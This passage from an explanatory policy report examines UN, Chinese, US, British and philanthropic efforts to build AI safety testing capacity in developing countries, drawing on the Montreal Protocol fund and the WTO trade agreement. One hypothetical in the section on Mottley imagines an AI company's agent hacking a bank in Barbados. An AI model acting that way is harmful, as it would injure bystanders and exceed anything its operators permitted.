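Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also include support so that every country could put these into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

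The promise of support matters most for lower-resource states, because without it a common approach to testing could leave them with a standard they lacked the means to apply. Guterres also wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms, and to be better able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.

Guterres set a one-year deadline for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The deadline is not binding, and he will have left office long before it passes. Governments could meet it by agreeing on principles and postponing decisions about funding.

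#### What Mottley proposed

Mottley argued that a country cannot protect its people from AI systems it cannot understand or regulate. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

She also agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of buying the technology.

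A kill switch could work for a closed model that a ministry uses under contract, but it would not stop criminals from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. Barbados would also need people who could tell when to use the switch, and investigators who could show whose agent had attacked the bank. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

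Small states also have little bargaining power. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, an AI safety agreement he had promoted, before selling in a market. A company might accept such terms to keep its French customers but stop selling in Barbados. The Caribbean states would have a better chance of getting companies to accept such terms if they all put the same conditions in their contracts.

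#### What the Call asks for

The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports that participants also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and for shared regional pools of graphics processors to give each country a basic level of computing power.

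They also supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Norway and Finland had issued such a call, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed before the summit. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

Press accounts of the Call mention no funding amount, donor or deadline for investment. The processor pools need not be expensive. If five regions each bought ten eight-chip servers, and each server cost $135,000 a year to own, as assumed earlier, the total would be $6.75 million a year. That would give testers in each region 80 chips, but it would not cover the testers' pay.

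The summit did give these demands some publicity. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN's annual gathering, compared with three in 2017. Publicity can help a government ask for money, but donors have made similar statements before. The declaration of the India AI Impact Summit, which 86 countries signed in February 2026, contained only voluntary initiatives, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

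### The UN network of centres

The UN has made more progress with a network of AI centres than with the fund. The 2025 report invited governments to create such centres and offer them to a UN-supported network, partly to channel contributions of expertise and equipment. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions.

The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 after almost two years of preparation. Fudan University in Shanghai, which hosts the Chinese member, reports in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) that members from 19 countries and organisations had joined by then. Representatives of the African Union and twelve countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea, India, Brazil, Germany and China, signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony. In November Guterres put the number of centres at 27, in five regions.

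The members plan to develop a shared curriculum, widen access to open computing power and data, and organise academic exchanges. None of these plans specifically covers testing models, although the curriculum could easily include a course on evaluation. So far, the network has mostly set up its own organisation, with members, a framework and a temporary secretariat. There is no published count of people trained or computing hours supplied.

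Kenya belongs to both this network and the Network of AI safety institutes. It could help connect the two, for example by using the mobile-money fraud tasks it wrote in 2025 to train people at other African centres. This would cost little, but Kenya would need permission to reuse the material.

### China

China has made the most detailed public promises to developing countries. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it offered 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. It also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, and to bring its weather-warning system, MAZU, to 30 countries. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (王, 2026), an article for the state-run China News Service, lists these pledges.

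If China divided the training places equally among the roughly 130 members of the Group of 77, each country would get about eight a year. That could substantially help a government with no specialists, if some of the courses taught evaluation. The published pledges do not specify how many would.

MAZU is in use at a port in Djibouti, where dock workers get text messages about extreme weather up to 24 hours ahead. This is evidence that China has delivered something useful, but it helps Djibouti adopt AI rather than evaluate it. Djibouti would still need someone to compare the warnings with the actual weather to count false alarms and find missed storms.

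Fudan's centre comes closer to supporting evaluation. It has taught officials and researchers from the Global South about AI ethics and safety governance, and run a workshop with the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. These courses may help officials write rules or question a supplier, but Fudan's account does not indicate that the students tested models themselves.

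#### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, headquartered in Shanghai. Ten are African, twelve are Asian, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Safe development is one of the organisation's aims under the agreement. The organisation has almost three times as many founding members as the Network has members, but it has not yet published a test.

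China presents the organisation as the latest step in a longer programme. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which passed without a vote, and issued an action plan. In October 2026 it published a progress report on the plan. Its foreign ministry then invited more countries to join the organisation, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). China wrote the progress report, so recipients' accounts would be better evidence of what the programme has achieved.

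### The United States, Britain, India and foundations

In September 2024, the US State Department and eight companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised more than $100 million to help developing countries with computing power, skills and local data. A new administration took office four months later and cut foreign aid heavily. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. The programme is meant to spread American technology and standards, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries.

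A buyer could gain good technology and cheap finance from the programme. But the order treats foreign governments as customers and does not require exporters to let them test the models. The main US contribution to shared evaluation is technical work by its CAISI, which built the version of the hacking exercises that other institutes ran in July 2025.

Britain supports both adoption and evaluation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, it announced an £80 million programme for AI in development, starting in Africa, with partners including Canada and the Gates Foundation. The programme's aims included creating or expanding at least eight research laboratories at African universities and helping at least ten countries write rules for AI. AISI has also made its evaluation software, Inspect, freely available. A laboratory that builds farming tools may never use it, so the British government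 could do more for evaluation by asking some of the laboratories it funds to test models.

India is both a recipient and a sponsor of capacity building. It had to negotiate with Washington for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but it also hosted the February 2026 summit and, with China and Senegal, led the preparations for the UN's network of centres. Its experience of subsidising computing power at home could help poorer countries, although the $1.25 billion programme itself is only for India.

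Foundations have also promised large sums. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for AI in the public interest. Much smaller grants have already produced evaluation work. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the computing in Sunbird AI's Ugandan study, and the Lacuna Fund helped support the IrokoBench language tests.

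| Sponsor | Promise | Documented delivery | Help with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | $1–3 billion | None | Possible, but not a separate item |
| UN network of centres | Courses, shared computing power and data | 27 centres and a framework | No specific plan |
| China | 5,000 training places, regional centres, weather warnings in 30 countries | Weather warnings in Djibouti, courses for officials, a new organisation | Some teaching on safety governance |
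| United States | Over $100 million in 2024, then a programme to export American AI | Hacking exercises that other institutes use | Technical tools |
| Britain | £80 million with partners | Inspect | Free software and joint tests |
| Foundations | $400 million through Current AI and its partners | Grants for African datasets and studies | Yes, for particular projects |

The table probably understates what has been delivered, because sponsors publicise new programmes more widely than their results. It still suggests that the size of a promise does not reliably indicate how useful it will be to testers. A free tool or one well-chosen grant has done more for evaluation than most of the large announcements.

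### Competition for partners

The United States and China each want developing countries to use their technology. Their rivalry can increase the help they offer, and a government with two possible suppliers can ask both for better terms. For example, Malawi could buy from whichever company promised a stable model version, an account for testers and 30 days' notice of changes.

A government risks having to choose between the United States and China. The US licensing rule of November 2026 already affects foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies. A country that builds its computing centre with American chips may therefore be unable to rent them freely to Chinese customers. A country that relies on Chinese models may find it harder to take part in American programmes.

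Neither sponsor has a strong reason to pay for tests that could embarrass its own companies, but each has a better reason to fund tests of the other's models. A lower-resource institute could accept money from both, publish all its results and test every supplier's models with the same questions. This would make favouritism easier to spot, though it would not remove the sponsors' influence.

### Do the programmes make countries more dependent?

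Help can create dependence even if the sponsor means well. Suppose a company gives Malawi's health ministry free use of a chatbot for two years. The ministry trains its nurses on the chatbot, connects it to other software and stores patients' records in the company's format. When the free period ends, the ministry could refuse to pay, but switching suppliers might cost more than the new bill.

The UN's report warns that countries without capacity risk becoming "merely consumers" of foreign AI, yet one of its own proposals could lead to that outcome. Companies would offer cheap services in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A country that gained cheap computing power this way could lose its best engineers to the company that supplied it.

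Companies have a commercial interest in fast adoption. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Both statements may be true, but a ministry whose supplier urges faster adoption should still ask who will pay for the safety tests.

#### The sponsors' reply

China says its help is meant to end dependence. Its progress report calls access to technology the starting point and independent development the goal (李 and 谢, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The report also promises open-source technology and respect for each country's control over its digital affairs. The China News Service article accuses some Western countries of using access to AI tools as a threat. Many governments may find that accusation persuasive after the US government cut off foreign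 users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Open-weight models make a country less dependent in one important respect, because nobody can switch off a copy it has downloaded. But the country may still rely on the original developer for improvements and on foreign companies for chips. A ministry that cannot test the model also has to trust someone else's claim that it is safe.

The UN replies that recipients would decide. The fund would give money in response to countries' own requests, recipients' representatives would sit on its steering committee, and companies' contributions would have to fit national strategies. These rules would help most if recipients had enough votes to reject a bad offer.

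A poor government might also reasonably prefer depending on a foreign supplier to having no service at all. If a foreign chatbot helps an overworked nurse find the right treatment, refusing it would do harm too. The ministry can limit the risk of dependence by keeping its own records and test questions in formats that any supplier can use. Sponsors who paid for these as well as for the chatbot would make it easier for the ministry to switch suppliers, which would be good evidence that they did not want to trap it.

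### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators. Developing countries had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay to fix it. China and India planned to make many more refrigerators and would not join without financial help.

In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million to come if China and India joined, which both soon did. Rich countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions. For 2024 to 2026, the members agreed on a $965 million budget, close to the smallest version of Guterres's fund.

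The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs created by the rules. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line. A standard line costs $2 million, and one that works without CFCs costs $2.3 million. The fund would cover the extra $300,000, and the company would pay the rest. This limits what donors spend and gives both sides a number to negotiate over.

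Developing countries also got an extra ten years to meet the first limits. They have half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most donors and most recipients, so neither group can overrule the other.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund worked well because countries knew which chemicals they had to phase out and by when, and because companies had developed substitutes. Donors benefited from every cut, since CFCs released in any country damage the ozone layer for everyone. The protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a further reason to join. The fund also pays for small offices that collect data and enforce the ozone rules in about 145 developing countries. These offices need money every year, as an AI testing team would.

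Payment did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had received money from the fund to stop using the chemical. The scientists found the problem by measuring the air, which no company could prevent. Outsiders have no comparable way to check AI systems without companies' cooperation, so a fund for AI would need the right to inspect systems and repeat some of the tests it had paid for.

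### The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took a different approach when it set out to speed up customs procedures. Its Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, lets each developing country sort the agreement's measures into three categories:

- Category A measures apply when the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the least developed countries.
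- Category B measures apply after a transition period.
- Category C measures apply after a transition period and once the country has acquired the capacity through outside help.

A country might start publishing its customs fees at once, but use Category C for a computer system through which traders submit all their documents. If it still lacks the capacity when the date arrives, it can ask for more time. Five independent experts may then examine its case, and other members cannot bring a dispute over that measure during this process.

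This made it easier for poor countries to sign, because they did not have to promise what they could not do. It also let donors see exactly what each country needed. Most governments wanted faster customs anyway, since border delays hurt their own exporters.

The agreement is weaker on funding. Donors agreed to help on terms both sides accept, but did not create a fund with fixed contributions like the Montreal Protocol's. A country can therefore wait a long time for help with an expensive measure. It also has some reason to put a measure in Category C even if it could pay for it, because the delay carries no penalty and a donor may pay.

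### What an AI equivalent would need

The Montreal Protocol's fund helps pay for countries to meet their treaty obligations, but there is no comparable international obligation to test AI. Guterres's framework could create one if governments agreed on it. They could then use a timetable like the WTO's to decide when each part would take effect.

| When the duty starts | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| At once | Name an official who can switch off a public AI system, and publish a list of such systems |
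| On a date the country chooses | Give users a way to report harmful answers |
| Once the country has the capacity | Test high-risk systems in local languages before using them |

The third row is riskier for AI than for customs reform, because an untested medical chatbot could injure patients while the ministry waits for help, whereas a slow border costs traders money. Countries could agree on a temporary safeguard, such as requiring a nurse to read every answer until somebody has tested the system. They would also need shorter transition periods than Montreal's, because few AI models will still be in use after ten years.

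The third duty would be fairly cheap. Suppose Malawi uses 20 high-risk systems. At the prices assumed for the medical chatbots, a first test of one system costs about $1,740, most of it for writing the questions. Two retests at $410 each bring the total to about $2,560 per system, or roughly $51,000 for all 20. Employing two officials at $25,000 each would raise the total to about $101,000 a year. If all 92 vulnerable states had the same costs, they would need about $9.3 million a year. This estimate excludes tests of frontier models' dangerous capabilities, which would still need specialist institutes.

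Donors might be less willing to pay for capacity building than for ozone protection, because safer AI answers in Chichewa hardly affect their own citizens. A fund could therefore help countries run local tests in return for incident reports, which are useful to every country.

Suppliers could also pay for testing. Medicines regulators commonly charge companies for reviewing their products, and a health ministry could charge each company bidding for a chatbot contract a few thousand dollars. The ministry would choose the testers and keep the fee whatever the testers found, so that a company could not buy a good result. The fee would have to stay low, because a company that expects to earn little in Malawi might otherwise not bid.
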